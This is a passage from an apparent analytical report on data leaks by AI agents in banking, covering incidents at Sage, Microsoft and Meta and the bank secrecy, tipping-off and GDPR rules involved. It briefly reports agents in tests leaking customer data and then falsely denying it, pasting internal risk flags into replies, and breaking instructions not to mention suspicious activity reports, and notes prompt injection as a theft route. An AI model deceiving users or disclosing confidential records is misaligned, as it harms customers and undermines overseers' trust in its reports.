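The cause is less certain at Sage, which sells accounting software. In January 2025 a customer asked Sage Copilot, the company's assistant, for recent invoices and received data from other customers' accounts, according to a source quoted by The Register. *Accounting Firm’s AI Caught Telling Customers About Each Others’ Financial Records* (Landymore) also reports that Sage called it a "minor issue" and said the assistant had shown unrelated business information but no invoices. Sage took the assistant offline for several hours and fixed the problem.

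Landymore treats the incident as a sign that AI models are hard to control. That may be right, but a search that didn't check which customer was asking would produce the same result, and Sage didn't give a cause in its statement.

Banks have exposed customers' data to other customers even without a language model. SecurityWeek reported that an older bug at JPMorgan Chase may have shown customers other people's balances, transactions and account numbers on its website and app. At Lloyds, a software fault sent data to the wrong users, according to CXM's *Banking Glitch and Health Data Leaks Draw Regulatory Attention*. If an agent shows a customer somebody else's payment, the bank therefore needs to examine the search and the login session as well as the model.

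Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office workers, summarised emails in the sent and draft folders even when companies had labelled them confidential to keep it from processing them. Turner reported that Microsoft identified the bug in January 2026, blamed a code issue and deployed a fix. A bank might use similar labels to keep an internal fraud note away from its agent, but they would work only if the software that fetches the records enforces them.

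### An assistant that reset passwords for strangers

Meta's support assistant for Instagram could help locked-out users back into their accounts. From 17 April 2026, attackers used it to take over other people's accounts, and Meta did not discover this until 31 May. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) put the number affected at 20,225.

A user could ask the assistant to email a password reset link. The software should have checked that the email address matched the one on the account, but a bug in a separate piece of code made it send the link to whatever address the user gave, according to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026). An attacker could then set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication. Meta does not know what the attackers read, and it treats its count of victims as an upper bound because some owners may have reset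 their own passwords.

Meta says the assistant worked properly, while Gizmodo wrote that hackers had "tricked" the chatbot. Both descriptions can be true, since the attackers made their request through the chatbot, but Meta's is more useful to a bank because a model cannot verify who owns an email address unless another system checks. The same bug behind an ordinary web form would have let the attackers in just as easily.

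Meta switched the assistant off, cancelled the reset links and made affected users prove their identity again. It promised to fix the check before bringing the tool back. A bank whose agent can change a customer's email address or phone number needs the same check in its own software, and a second factor limits the damage if that check fails.

### How far the models were to blame

Five of the eight incidents had ordinary causes: software errors, a weak password and stolen tokens. An employee caused the one at Community Bank, and the cause at Sage remains unknown. The model's behaviour clearly contributed only at the unnamed business bank, where the attack also required a fault in the website.

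These cases are not a representative sample, however, and most of the explanations come from the companies involved. A company may find it easier to admit to a bug it has fixed than to a weakness in the model that it cannot remove. Mistakes by a model may also be harder to notice, because a software bug can affect thousands of people at once, while a model may leak data in a single conversation and then falsely deny it to the user, as agents often did in the *AgentTell* tests. Few real leaks caused by a model are on record, but this is weak evidence that they are rare.

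In October 2026, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that banks have also detected AI agents inside customers' accounts, but those agents belong to the customers.

### Breaches in which attackers used AI

Attackers can use AI to break into a bank that has no AI agent. In October 2026, Shinhan Bank in South Korea disclosed a breach that affected about 25,000 customers. Someone had bypassed the login of a service that loan agents use to check applications, exposing data that included customers' incomes and borrowing limits. The next day, KB Kookmin Bank reported a leak affecting 119 customers through a mobile system for employees, and Hana Bank reported one affecting 89 customers through a sales support system.

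Lee (2026), in *Shinhan, Kookmin, Hana data breaches fuel concerns over AI-powered cyberattacks*, cites local media reports that a server the Shinhan attackers may have used held traces of a Chinese-language AI tool for testing computer defences. Investigators suspect that the server tried stolen usernames and passwords in bulk. South Korea's financial regulators sent investigators to the banks and shared the attackers' internet addresses with other agencies. None of the three entry points was an assistant for customers, so the breaches provide little evidence about the risks of a bank's own agent.

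## Does bank secrecy law let customer data pass through a language model?

Bank secrecy law usually lets a bank send customer information to an outside model provider, but the bank needs a legal ground, which varies by country. In England the safest ground is the customer's express consent. Singapore and Luxembourg have exceptions for outsourcing. The Swiss statute has no such exception, so a bank there has to rely on a customer waiver or on the provider's status as its contractor. None of these grounds helps a bank if its agent shows the wrong person a customer's payment.

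### The English duty

English judges established the duty of bank confidentiality in 1924, when the Court of Appeal decided *Tournier v National Provincial and Union Bank of England*. Tournier owed his bank just over £9 and had stopped repaying it. His branch manager learned that a cheque made out to Tournier had ended up with a bookmaker. The manager telephoned Tournier's employer and mentioned both the debt and the bookmaker, and the employer did not renew Tournier's contract.

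The court held that a bank implicitly promises to keep secret the state of a customer's account, the customer's transactions and anything else it learns about the customer through keeping the account. Two of the three judges held that this promise also covered what the bank knew about the bookmaker, although the bank had learned of him through the account of another customer, who had written the cheque.

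The duty has four exceptions: a bank may disclose information if the law compels it, if the bank has a duty to the public to do so, if the bank's own interests require it, or if the customer consents, expressly or by implication. McDonald (2026), in *A Bank's Duty of Confidentiality*, finds that dozens of statutes have enormously expanded the exception for legal compulsion since 1924. The courts have been much more reluctant to widen the exceptions for the bank's own interests and for implied consent.

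The duty is part of a contract, so breaking it is not in itself a crime, and a bank can break it without meaning to. Hong Kong also applies the common-law duty. *A conceptual overview of bank secrecy* describes Singapore's statutory exceptions as arguably wider than Hong Kong's.

### The Swiss, Singapore and Luxembourg statutes

Article 47 of the Swiss Banking Act (*Bankengesetz*) makes it a crime to reveal a secret learned in certain roles. It covers a bank's directors, officers, employees, liquidators and *Beauftragte* (contractors who carry out tasks for the bank), as well as the directors and employees of audit firms. The English translation of a nearly identical provision in the *Federal Act of 15 June 2018 on Financial Institutions* (2018) uses the word "agent" for such a contractor, not for an AI agent.

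Someone who intentionally breaks Swiss bank secrecy faces up to three years in prison or a monetary penalty. The maximum rises to five years if the offender gains financially or helps someone else do so. Negligence carries a fine of up to 250,000 francs. The duty continues after the person leaves the job.

In Singapore, section 47 of *The Banking Act* forbids a bank and its officers from disclosing customer information "in any way" to anyone else unless the Act expressly allows it. The Third Schedule lists the permitted purposes, with the recipients and conditions for each. Customers can permit a disclosure in writing, and banks can disclose information to companies that perform outsourced functions. An individual who breaks the rule faces a fine of up to S$125,000, up to three years in prison, or both. A company faces a fine of up to S$250,000.

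A Singapore bank cannot rely on the exceptions in Tournier. According to Singapore Law Watch's *Banking and Finance*, the country's Court of Appeal held in Susilawati v American Express Bank (2009) that section 47 is now the exclusive regime.

Article 41 of Luxembourg's *Law of 5 April 1993 on the financial sector* applies to supervised financial companies, their directors and employees, and "the other persons who work for" them. Its penalties, set by article 458 of the Penal Code, are eight days to six months in prison and a fine of 500 to 5,000 euros. Paragraph 2a contains detailed exceptions for outsourcing.

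| Law | Sending the 84 euro payment to a model provider | Showing it to the wrong person |
|---|---|---|
| England | Breach of contract unless the customer consents or another exception applies | Breach of contract, even by accident |
| Switzerland | Lawful with a valid waiver; arguably lawful if the provider is the bank's contractor | Crime if someone acted intentionally; fine if someone was negligent |
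| Singapore | Lawful with written permission, or as outsourcing that meets the supervisor's conditions | Offence by the bank or its officer; the section does not mention intent |
| Luxembourg | Lawful if the provider is a supervised local company with a criminal duty of secrecy, or if the customer accepts the outsourcing | Crime, probably only if someone disclosed it knowingly |

### Is the provider part of the bank?

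A bank could argue that the payment record never reaches an outsider because the model provider is its helper. The bank's own staff may read account records, and the provider does similar work on the bank's instructions.

In England, the argument that a model provider is not an outsider is weak. In *Primary Group UK Ltd v Royal Bank of Scotland plc* (2014), the bank passed a customer's confidential information to its subsidiary to get an insurance industry view. The court held the bank liable but awarded only nominal damages. If a subsidiary counts as an outsider, a separate cloud company probably does too. However, the bank wanted the subsidiary's opinion for its own benefit, whereas a model provider helps the bank answer the customer.

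The argument is stronger in Switzerland. Article 47 imposes secrecy on contractors, which suggests that the legislature expected banks to share secrets with them. However, it does not expressly authorise the sharing, and it is unclear which AI suppliers count as contractors. *Deploying banking chatbots*, from CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, discusses a similar problem in contract law, where a bank can exclude liability for minor negligence by its "auxiliaries". Whether the language model's supplier is an auxiliary depends on its actual role, and the supply chain may also include a database supplier, a developer and an integrator. Under article 47, a provider that only runs the model on the bank's instructions has a better claim to be a contractor than one that also reads prompts for its own purposes.

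In Singapore, a bank needs an exception to pass customer data to a model provider, because the *Banking Act 1970* defines "person" to include a corporation and the provider therefore counts as another person. A Luxembourg bank could argue that the provider is one of the "other persons who work for" it, but that phrase probably doesn't cover every supplier, since the law would then have little need for separate rules on outsourcing.

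### Did the customer consent in the terms?

English courts rarely find implied consent. In Turner v Royal Bank of Scotland, the bank had answered enquiries about its customers' creditworthiness and argued that customers had implicitly consented because the practice was long-standing. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument. According to an account on the legal news site Mondaq, the customer had not known of the practice, and the bank had made considerable efforts to conceal it.

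By the same reasoning, a customer who asks her bank about an 84-euro payment does not agree to have its details shared with another company if nothing in the app tells her this will happen. Express consent is much safer. Starling asks customers to opt in to its assistant. For secrecy purposes, an opt-in screen works best if it also explains that an outside company runs the model.

Article 47 of the Swiss Act does not mention consent, but secrecy protects the customer, so she can waive it. A waiver deep in the general terms is less reliable. CDBF notes that Swiss rules on unusual clauses can defeat a bank's exclusion of liability, and a court might also apply them to an unexpected waiver of secrecy. Singapore requires written permission, so using the chat window is not enough on its own, though a recorded acceptance in the app probably counts as writing.

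A customer can waive only the secrecy the bank owes her. Her list of payments may include a transfer from a friend who uses the same bank, and the bank owes the friend secrecy too. Tournier supports this, since the majority protected information about one customer that the bank had found through another's account. The bank can show her the transfer because she took part in it, but her consent less clearly allows the bank to send the friend's name to a model provider.

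### Do the outsourcing exceptions apply?

Singapore's exception covers disclosure "solely in connection with" operational functions that the bank has outsourced. Answering customers' questions about payments is clearly an operational function. The "solely" requirement is harder to meet, because many providers keep prompts for a time to detect misuse. A bank could argue that this monitoring is part of a secure service, but it also protects the public and the provider from its other customers, which is not the bank's function. Zero data retention, or a log that stays in the bank's own cloud account, largely avoids the problem. Training a general model on the prompts would be much harder to defend.

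A provider that receives data under this exception commits an offence if it passes the data on, unless the Third Schedule allows it or a court orders it. The bank therefore needs to know whether a cloud company will share prompts with the model's developer, as Google Cloud requires for Claude Fable 5.

The Third Schedule also lets the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the bank supervisor, set conditions for work done abroad. Conventus Law (2021) described proposed notices under a new section 47A that would set conditions for disclosing customer information to outsourced providers. PwC's *MAS outsourcing notices* summarises the requirements, which include checks on the provider, a written agreement and access controls. These requirements apply even to some one-off services that are not material to the bank.

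One of Luxembourg's two exceptions to bank secrecy lets a bank share information without the customer's consent under a service contract with a supervised Luxembourg company that has its own criminal duty of secrecy. Until 2018, banks could share information only with other banks and authorised support firms of this kind, according to Elvinger Hoss' *Banking secrecy* (2018). The International Bar Association's *Outsourcing versus Luxembourg professional secrecy* describes the 2018 reform as an effort to make Luxembourg a hub for outsourcing by financial groups.

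Large American model providers are unlikely to meet those conditions, so a bank that uses one will need the wider exception from 2018. The customer must have accepted the outsourcing, the type of information the bank sends, and the country where the provider is established. Everyone with access to the information must also have a duty of secrecy, by law or by agreement.

These conditions do not fit a chat very well. The bank can describe "payment data" in advance, but the customer might mention an illness while explaining why she forgot a purchase. A bank that switches to a provider in another country will also need a new acceptance from the customer. Acceptance can follow any information procedure the parties have agreed on, so a bank may be able to rely on a notice procedure in its terms instead of asking for a new signature.

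English law has no general outsourcing exception. A bank might argue that using a model provider falls under the exception for disclosures its own interests require, but McDonald considers that exception unlikely to apply when a bank simply wants to improve its commercial position. It is also difficult for a bank to argue that it has to use an outside provider when it could run a smaller model on its own machines.

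### Does it matter if no person reads the text?

Traditionally, secrecy is broken only when another person learns the secret. If a model uses the payment record to produce an answer within seconds and the provider keeps no copy, nobody outside the bank may learn that the customer spent 84 euros. On this view, the provider is like a telephone company that carries a call without listening to it.

The wording of the statutes makes it risky to argue that processing by machine is not disclosure. Singapore forbids disclosure to another person "in any way", and a company is a person. Singapore Law Watch reports that before the 2001 reform, section 47 made it difficult for banks to outsource data processing. Parliament would not have needed to relax the law for outsourcing if processing by machine had never counted as disclosure. Luxembourg's exceptions also concern the "communication" of information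 to a service provider, whether or not anyone there reads it.

English and Swiss law are less clear. Tournier forbids a bank to "divulge" information, and article 47 uses the verb *offenbaren* (reveal), but neither was written with language models in mind. A court could decide that a secret is revealed as soon as the provider can read it, or only when someone actually does.

The argument is most plausible when the provider retains no customer data and no human reviews it. It is much weaker if the provider's staff can open the prompts to check for abuse. A bank would be unwise to rely on the argument alone.

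### Are encryption and missing names enough?

Encryption protects data on the way to the provider and in storage, but an ordinary language model has to process readable text, so the provider still receives the payment record. But if the bank holds the keys to the stored log, the provider cannot read that log later without the bank's help. Some cloud companies also offer confidential computing, in which the hardware shields data from their staff during processing. This supports the argument that the provider never learns the secret, though the protection depends on the hardware working as designed.

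Removing names is more effective, especially in Singapore. The Act's definition of customer information excludes anything "not referable to any named customer", as Singapore Law Watch explains. If the provider receives only "explain a card payment of 84 euros", the bank has a good argument that section 47 does not apply. But the bank can still match the request to the customer, and the definition does not specify whose ability to identify the customer counts. The safer reading is that the provider must have no practical way to do so.

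A similar argument should work under English, Swiss and Luxembourg law, because a payment that the recipient cannot link to anyone reveals little about a customer's affairs. The argument fails if the filter misses a name, or if ten payments in a small town identify the customer even without a name.

### Foreign servers and foreign courts

Using a model abroad does not automatically break any of these laws. The main problem is that a foreign court or government may order the provider to hand over its copy of the customer data. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data from providers within American jurisdiction even if the data are stored in another country. They can therefore demand copies that an American company keeps in a European data centre.

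The exceptions for legal compulsion mostly concern domestic law. Article 47 of the Swiss Act makes an exception only for federal and cantonal duties to testify or to inform an authority. In Singapore, the exception for criminal investigations lists specific Singapore statutes. A foreign-owned bank there may answer certain requests from its parent's supervisor, but its answers must not include deposit information. A provider in Singapore's outsourcing category may obey "an order of court", but the section does not specify whether a foreign court's order qualifies.

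England takes a similar approach. In X AG v A Bank (1983), the High Court stopped the London branch of an American bank from giving customers' records to a grand jury in New York. The location of the records can decide the outcome. In an Isle of Man case reported by Mondaq, the judge, Deemster Corlett, granted a declaration but said he might well have refused it if the account information had been on the island. A bank that sends records abroad may therefore weaken its customer's protection at home.

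The bank may not hear about the order, because the authorities can serve it on the provider. The contract can require the provider to notify the bank and challenge the order where the law allows. Keeping less data helps more, because the provider cannot hand over a prompt it has already deleted. If only the bank has the encryption key, the provider can hand over only encrypted text.

### Showing the record to the wrong person

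The arguments that help a bank justify sending customer data to a provider are of little use when the agent shows a stranger details of a customer's payment. The customer did not agree to the disclosure, the stranger is not a supplier, and a person has read the text. In England, the bank has broken its promise of confidentiality, whether an impostor, a faulty search or the model caused the disclosure.

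Showing a payment without a name can still breach bank secrecy if the person who sees it knows who made it. Suppose a customer's payment of 84 euros to a shop in Lyon appears in another customer's chat, with no name or card number. The other customer learns nothing about an identifiable person, and the payment may fall outside Singapore's definition of customer information. But if the first customer's former partner sees the same payment on her unlocked phone, he knows it is hers, and the disclosure can be a breach.

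Prompt injection also raises the question in England of whether a bank "divulges" data that an attacker steals. A bank can plausibly argue that it does not divulge what a burglar takes from its vault, but the argument is weaker when the bank's own software writes the message and sends it to the attacker.

### Who commits the offence if nobody meant to disclose anything?

None of these laws can bind software. The Singapore Act defines "officer" to include a director, secretary or employee, and "employee" to include an individual on secondment. A language model is none of these. It is also not a contractor under Swiss law, because it cannot accept a mandate or pay a fine. The question is therefore whether the law can hold the bank or one of its staff responsible for what the software did.

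Singapore and Luxembourg impose the duty on the bank as well as on individuals. When the agent reveals a record, the bank has disclosed it, just as it would by posting a statement to the wrong address. Singapore's section 47 does not mention intent or negligence, but the bank is not necessarily guilty of every accidental disclosure, because common-law courts often presume that a crime requires a guilty mind. In Luxembourg, lawyers generally understand article 458 of the Penal Code to require a knowing disclosure, so an accidental leak may not be a crime.

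Switzerland has the largest gap. Article 47 does not list the bank among those who can commit the offence, so a prosecutor has to identify a responsible person. Under the general rules of the Swiss Criminal Code, a person acts intentionally if they consider a result possible and accept it. A manager who launched the agent after seeing test results in which it revealed other customers' payments could therefore have acted intentionally. A developer who let the agent take customer numbers from the model's text might be negligent.

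If no individual was careless enough to be convicted, the bank will probably avoid criminal liability too. Article 102 of the Criminal Code can make a company liable when its poor organisation prevents prosecutors from identifying the offender. But it does not cover minor offences that carry only a fine, such as negligent breach of bank secrecy. An accidental leak with many small causes may therefore go unpunished under article 47, although the supervisor can still act against the bank and the customer may have a civil claim.

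Article 47 also punishes anyone who tries to induce a breach of secrecy. It is doubtful whether this covers an attacker who plants instructions for a model, because the model has no duty of secrecy to breach. Prosecutors would probably use computer crime laws instead.

### Suspicious activity reports

Banks must keep some information secret even from the customer it concerns. In the United States and Britain, they must report suspected money laundering to the authorities and must not warn the customer that they have done so. In Britain, giving such a warning is an offence called tipping off.

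The American rule is part of the Bank Secrecy Act, which despite its name mainly requires banks to keep records and report to the government. A bank and its directors, officers, employees, agents and contractors may not tell anyone involved in a transaction that the bank has reported it, or reveal information that would let them work this out. The bank can still discuss the underlying facts, so its AI agent may show the customer the date and amount of a payment that appears in a report.

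In Britain, section 333A of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 makes it an offence for people who learn of a report through work in the regulated sector, which includes banking, to reveal it if doing so is likely to prejudice an investigation. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. A person who neither knows nor suspects that the disclosure would have this effect is not guilty.

A bank's agent could tip off a customer just by answering her question. Suppose the bank suspects that the merchant behind the 84 euros is laundering money, and has reported the customer's payments to that merchant. An analyst adds "report filed, do not tell customer" to the customer's record. The customer then asks why her next payment to the merchant has not gone through. The agent looks up the account status, and the tool also returns the analyst's note. The note enters the prompt, and the model gives her the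 true reason for the delay. One agent in Baek and colleagues' tests made the same kind of mistake when it pasted internal risk flags into a reply to a customer.

The agent can learn of a suspicious activity report without reading it. A British bank sometimes asks the National Crime Agency (NCA) for consent before it makes a suspicious payment, and may wait up to seven working days for a decision. A status code such as "awaiting NCA consent" would reveal the report as clearly as the analyst's note.

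A refusal to answer can also reveal that the bank has filed a report. If the agent tells most customers "we have not filed a report about you" but declines to answer the others, those customers can guess why. For this reason FinCEN, the American agency that receives the reports, advised banks in 2010 to keep the absence of a report confidential too.

As with bank secrecy, it may be hard to identify an offender. If nobody at the British bank knew that the agent could reveal reports, probably nobody has committed the offence, even though the customer now knows about the report. In the United States, criminal penalties require a wilful violation, but the authorities can impose smaller civil penalties on a bank for negligence.

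Models sometimes break instructions never to mention reports, so such an instruction is not a sufficient safeguard. It also does not stop a copy of the note from reaching the model provider, and the American regulation does not list technology suppliers among the permitted recipients of a report. The bank can avoid both problems by keeping investigators' notes and status codes out of every tool the agent can use. It can then give the agent one fixed message for all delayed payments.

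## What do European and British data protection laws require?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, lets a bank run an AI agent but makes the bank responsible for what the agent does with customers' data. Britain kept its own version, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU and amended it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The two laws still share most of their text. For a bank's agent, they differ most on automated decisions.

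European and British data protection laws protect personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable living person. They cover people who have no account at the bank, such as a friend named in a payment reference, but not companies, whose dealings bank secrecy does protect. A bank must comply with both data protection and secrecy rules, and a customer's waiver of secrecy does not always meet the GDPR's stricter conditions for consent.

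The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, published a report on agentic AI on 8 January 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The report shows how the regulator is thinking, though Inside Privacy points out that it is expressly not guidance. Its chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* rejects the idea that AI agents are legal entities. Organisations that use them remain responsible, even if they blame the software for errors.

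### When the model provider becomes a controller

The bank is the controller of the personal data in the conversation about the 84 euros, because it decided to offer the agent and chose which records the agent can read. A model provider that only runs the model for the bank is a processor. Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract between them. Under that contract, the provider must follow the bank's documented instructions, keep the data secure and confidential, get the bank's authorisation before passing data to another processor, and delete or return all the data when the service ends.

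Under article 28(10), a processor that decides for itself why and how to use the data becomes a controller for that use, whatever the contract calls it. For example, if the provider trains its next general model on the customer's transcript, it needs its own lawful basis, must tell her what it is doing and must answer her requests. If the bank agreed to the training, the bank also needs a lawful basis for handing over the transcript. If the contract forbade the training, the provider has broken the contract and the bank may have to report a data breach.

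The provider's monitoring for misuse is harder to classify, as it is under Singapore's outsourcing exception. If the provider alone decides what counts as misuse, which prompts its staff read and how long it keeps them, it looks more like a controller than a processor. Here too, keeping the log in the bank's own cloud account avoids much of the difficulty. The ICO lists the division of roles along the supply chain among the new risks of agentic AI, but does not settle how those roles should be divided.

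The rules on international transfers also apply when the provider is outside Europe. A European bank can send data to American companies that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which the EU's General Court upheld in September 2025, or it can use standard contract clauses. Storing the data in Europe does not always avoid these rules, because access by a provider's staff in America can also count as a transfer.

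### A lawful basis for answering the question

Article 6 of the GDPR requires a lawful basis for each use of personal data. The most obvious basis is the customer's contract with the bank, but in Meta v Bundeskartellamt (2023) the EU Court of Justice held that the processing must be objectively indispensable to the contract. Looking up a payment for a customer who asks about it probably qualifies. Sending the payment record to a language model is less certain to qualify, since the bank could show the customer the same record without one.

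Many banks will therefore prefer to rely on legitimate interests. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, explains the test in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The bank must identify a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, show that no less intrusive method would serve it, and check that the customer's interests do not outweigh it. The customer's reasonable expectations count in this last step. The EDPB accepts that developing a conversational agent to assist users can be a legitimate interest. A search that sends the model one payment should pass the test more easily than one that sends it a year of payments.

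Consent is a third possibility. Starling's opt-in might qualify, but consent under the GDPR must be specific and freely given, and the customer can withdraw it at any time.

### How much the agent may read and keep

Article 5 requires the bank to state its purposes and keep to them. "Answering customers' questions about their accounts" is a specific purpose, while "improving our services" could cover almost anything. The ICO warns that organisations may define an agent's purposes too broadly in order to cover every task it might take on. Using the 84 euro chat to draft a public help article would be a new purpose, so the bank would have to check that it is compatible with the original one.

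The bank must also use only the data it needs. For the unexplained payment, a search by amount fits this rule much better than a tool that always fetches the last ten payments. Some of the companies and experts the ICO consulted argued that agents perform better with more context. The regulator answers that a bank should not give an agent access to a database just because the data might be useful one day.

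Storage limits apply to each record separately. A bank could justify keeping an instruction to block a card for Starling's long retention period, because it may need the instruction as proof in a dispute. Keeping a customer's passing remark about a divorce for that long would be harder to justify, so the bank may need to delete some parts of a transcript earlier than others.

### Security and the impact assessment

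Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, not perfect security. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the Court of Justice held that a breach does not by itself prove that the controller's measures were inadequate, but that the controller must prove they were adequate. A bank would struggle to prove this if its software had accepted a customer number from the model's text, because the danger is well known and the remedy is simple.

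Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. An agent that reads many customers' payments using new technology that can make mistakes will nearly always meet that condition. The assessment must describe the data flows, the risks and the safeguards. If a high risk remains after the safeguards, article 36 requires the bank to consult the data protection authority before launch.

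### Seventy-two hours to report a leak

An accidental disclosure of personal data to one person is a personal data breach. Article 33 requires the bank to notify the authority, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If a stranger sees the 84 euro payment with no name attached, the bank may only have to record the incident. If the customer's former partner reads her payments, the risk may be high, and article 34 then requires the bank to tell her also. A processor that discovers a breach must inform the bank without undue delay.

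It is unclear when a bank becomes aware of a breach that a customer reports only to an AI agent. For example, the customer might type, "You've just shown me somebody else's payment", and the agent might apologise and close the chat. Under the EDPB's general guidance, the time limit for reporting a breach starts when the controller is reasonably certain that one has occurred, and the controller may carry out a short investigation first. The guidance does not cover a report that only software has received. A bank would still be unwise to argue that it knew nothing until an employee read the transcript weeks later, because the GDPR also expects it to have ways of detecting breaches promptly. The agent should therefore pass such messages to staff at once.

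### What the digital omnibus has changed so far

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing both the breach deadline and the definition of personal data as part of a package called the digital omnibus. Neither change is law. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks cannot start until the European Parliament also has a position. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Rudl expects it to have one in February.

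| Rule | EU law, December 2026 | Council's position | UK law, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Any information about an identifiable person | Same definition, with a new article on pseudonymised data | Essentially the same as the EU's |
| Deadline for reporting a breach | 72 hours | 96 hours | 72 hours |
| Breaches to report to the authority | All except those unlikely to cause a risk | Only those likely to cause a high risk | All except those unlikely to cause a risk |
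| Requests for a copy of one's data | Bank may refuse if manifestly unfounded or excessive | Easier to refuse | Bank need only make a reasonable and proportionate search |

The higher threshold would matter more to banks than the extra day. Many single-customer leaks create some risk but not a high one, so under the Council's text banks would not have to report them to the authority.

The proposed article on pseudonymised data concerns designs like Wells Fargo's, in which the model receives placeholders instead of names. The privacy association IAPP reported that the Commission wanted to add to the definition of personal data a principle it drew from EDPS v SRB, a September 2025 judgment. In that case, the Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient that has no realistic way of identifying anyone. White reports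 in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that member states refused to change the definition.

The Council's new article 25a would instead state the principle separately, but according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), anyone who processes data on another's behalf would always remain within the GDPR. A model provider acting as the bank's processor would therefore still need a full article 28 contract, even if it received only placeholders.

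### When customers type more than the bank asked for

Even if a bank restricts what its agent reads from the ledger, customers can still type whatever they like. If a customer writes, "I was in hospital that day, so perhaps my ex-husband Marc used the card," the bank then holds data about her health and an accusation against Marc.

Article 9 prohibits the use of health data and other special categories, such as trade union membership, unless an exception applies. Performance of a contract and legitimate interests are not among the exceptions. Explicit consent is one, but typing a sentence into a chat is unlikely to qualify. The exception for legal claims may cover the remark if she is disputing the payment. Otherwise, the bank can best protect itself with a short warning beside the text box, a filter that removes mention of the illness from the stored transcript, and a rule that keeps it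 out of the agent's memory.

Payment records raise the same problem. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that data that indirectly reveal a sensitive fact also fall under article 9. In the Meta case, it added that article 9's prohibition covers a whole set of data if the set contains one sensitive item and the organisation collects the items together and cannot separate them. On a strict reading, a union subscription in a list of ten payments makes the entire list special category data. That reading would cause difficulties for ordinary online banking as well as for AI.

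The ICO asks more narrowly whether the system could infer sensitive facts and use them. An agent that only lists a pharmacy payment has inferred nothing about the customer's health, but if it saves the note "probably diabetic", it has created new health data, and the bank needs an article 9 exception for that data.

Article 14 normally requires an organisation to inform people, such as Marc, when it has obtained their data from somebody else. A bank can usually rely on exceptions for disproportionate effort or a statutory duty of secrecy. But the accusation is still Marc's personal data, and the bank should not let the agent repeat it or act on it elsewhere.

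### A copy of the transcript and the inferences

Under article 15, the customer can ask for a copy of her personal data, which the bank must normally provide free of charge and within a month. She does not have to use a form or give a reason, so typing "send me everything you have on me" to the agent is a valid request, and the agent needs to pass it on. The copy should include the transcript, the agent's notes about her and any conclusions the bank has drawn, such as a label marking her as vulnerable or a likely fraud victim. The request also covers data that a processor holds for the bank.

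A Finnish case suggests that customers can also find out about an agent's searches of their records. A customer and former employee of Pankki S wanted to know who had looked at his records. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that he had a right to the dates and purposes of the searches, but not to the names of employees who had acted on the bank's instructions, unless he needed them to exercise his rights. By the same reasoning, a customer could ask when and why an agent accessed her account, but the bank could answer only if it had logged the agent's tool calls.

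When a bank gives a customer a copy of their data, it must protect other people's data, so it may have to remove a friend's name. British law also lets the bank withhold material if disclosing it would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime, which keeps a suspicious activity report out of the copy.

The ICO expects complex agents to make people's data harder to find. Britain's 2025 Act requires only a reasonable and proportionate search, but a bank will probably get little leniency if it scattered the data across several systems itself. The Council's proposal would also simplify how organisations handle "unfounded or excessive" requests, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

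### Erasure, and whether a model contains personal data

A customer can ask the bank to erase data it no longer needs. The bank will usually keep the record of the 84 euro payment, because anti-money-laundering rules require banks to keep transaction records for years, but the agent's note about the payment is easier to delete.

Deletion is difficult if a model was trained on her data. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and no single parameter contains the sentence about her hospital stay. The large providers do not train on business customers' prompts by default, so this mainly affects banks that train a model on their own old chats. A bank could retrain the model without her data, which is expensive, or try to block outputs about her, which leaves the data in place. Deletion is much simpler if the bank instead keeps transcripts in a database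 that the agent searches, because staff can delete a row.

A customer's right of erasure may extend to the AI model, depending on whether the model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that storing a language model does not amount to processing personal data. Five months later, the European Data Protection Board rejected any such general rule in Opinion 28/2024. The board considers that a model trained on personal data may retain that data in its parameters even if nobody designed it to.

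The EDPB considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set is "insignificant", and so is the likelihood that ordinary queries would produce such data, intentionally or not. Both assessments must take account of all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Authorities decide case by case and should examine the developer's evidence, such as the steps it took to limit personal data in training and the model's resistance to attack. A model built to reply with personal data from its training can never count as anonymous.

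Under the opinion, a bank that uses another company's model should also assess whether the developer lawfully obtained any personal data the model still contains. The bank should check where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement, and make a more thorough assessment where its own use is riskier. If the model is anonymous, unlawful training does not affect the lawfulness of the bank's later use. The opinion is addressed to the authorities and does not bind the courts, and it leaves special category data and automated decisions for other guidance.

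Since then, courts and legislators have moved towards allowing more training. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on its adult users' public posts. The ruling helps banks very little, because their chats are confidential. The Council's position would add an article, 88bis, confirming that developers and operators of AI can rely on legitimate interests. Sensitive data could remain in training sets only if it was there incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

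The campaign group noyb calls this an expropriation of Europeans' data. Its *AI* (2026) argues that the text would make almost any processing for AI automatically lawful, and that its safeguards only repeat existing duties. Cornelißen reads the text more cautiously and finds that the company must still weigh its interest against the person's. On either reading, the article would change only the GDPR, so a bank that trained a shared model on customers' chats would still have to comply with bank secrecy.

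### When the agent is wrong about a customer

If the agent tells the customer that the 84 euros went to an online casino when the merchant was a bookshop, it has made a false statement about an identifiable person, so the accuracy principle in article 5 applies. British law defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact".

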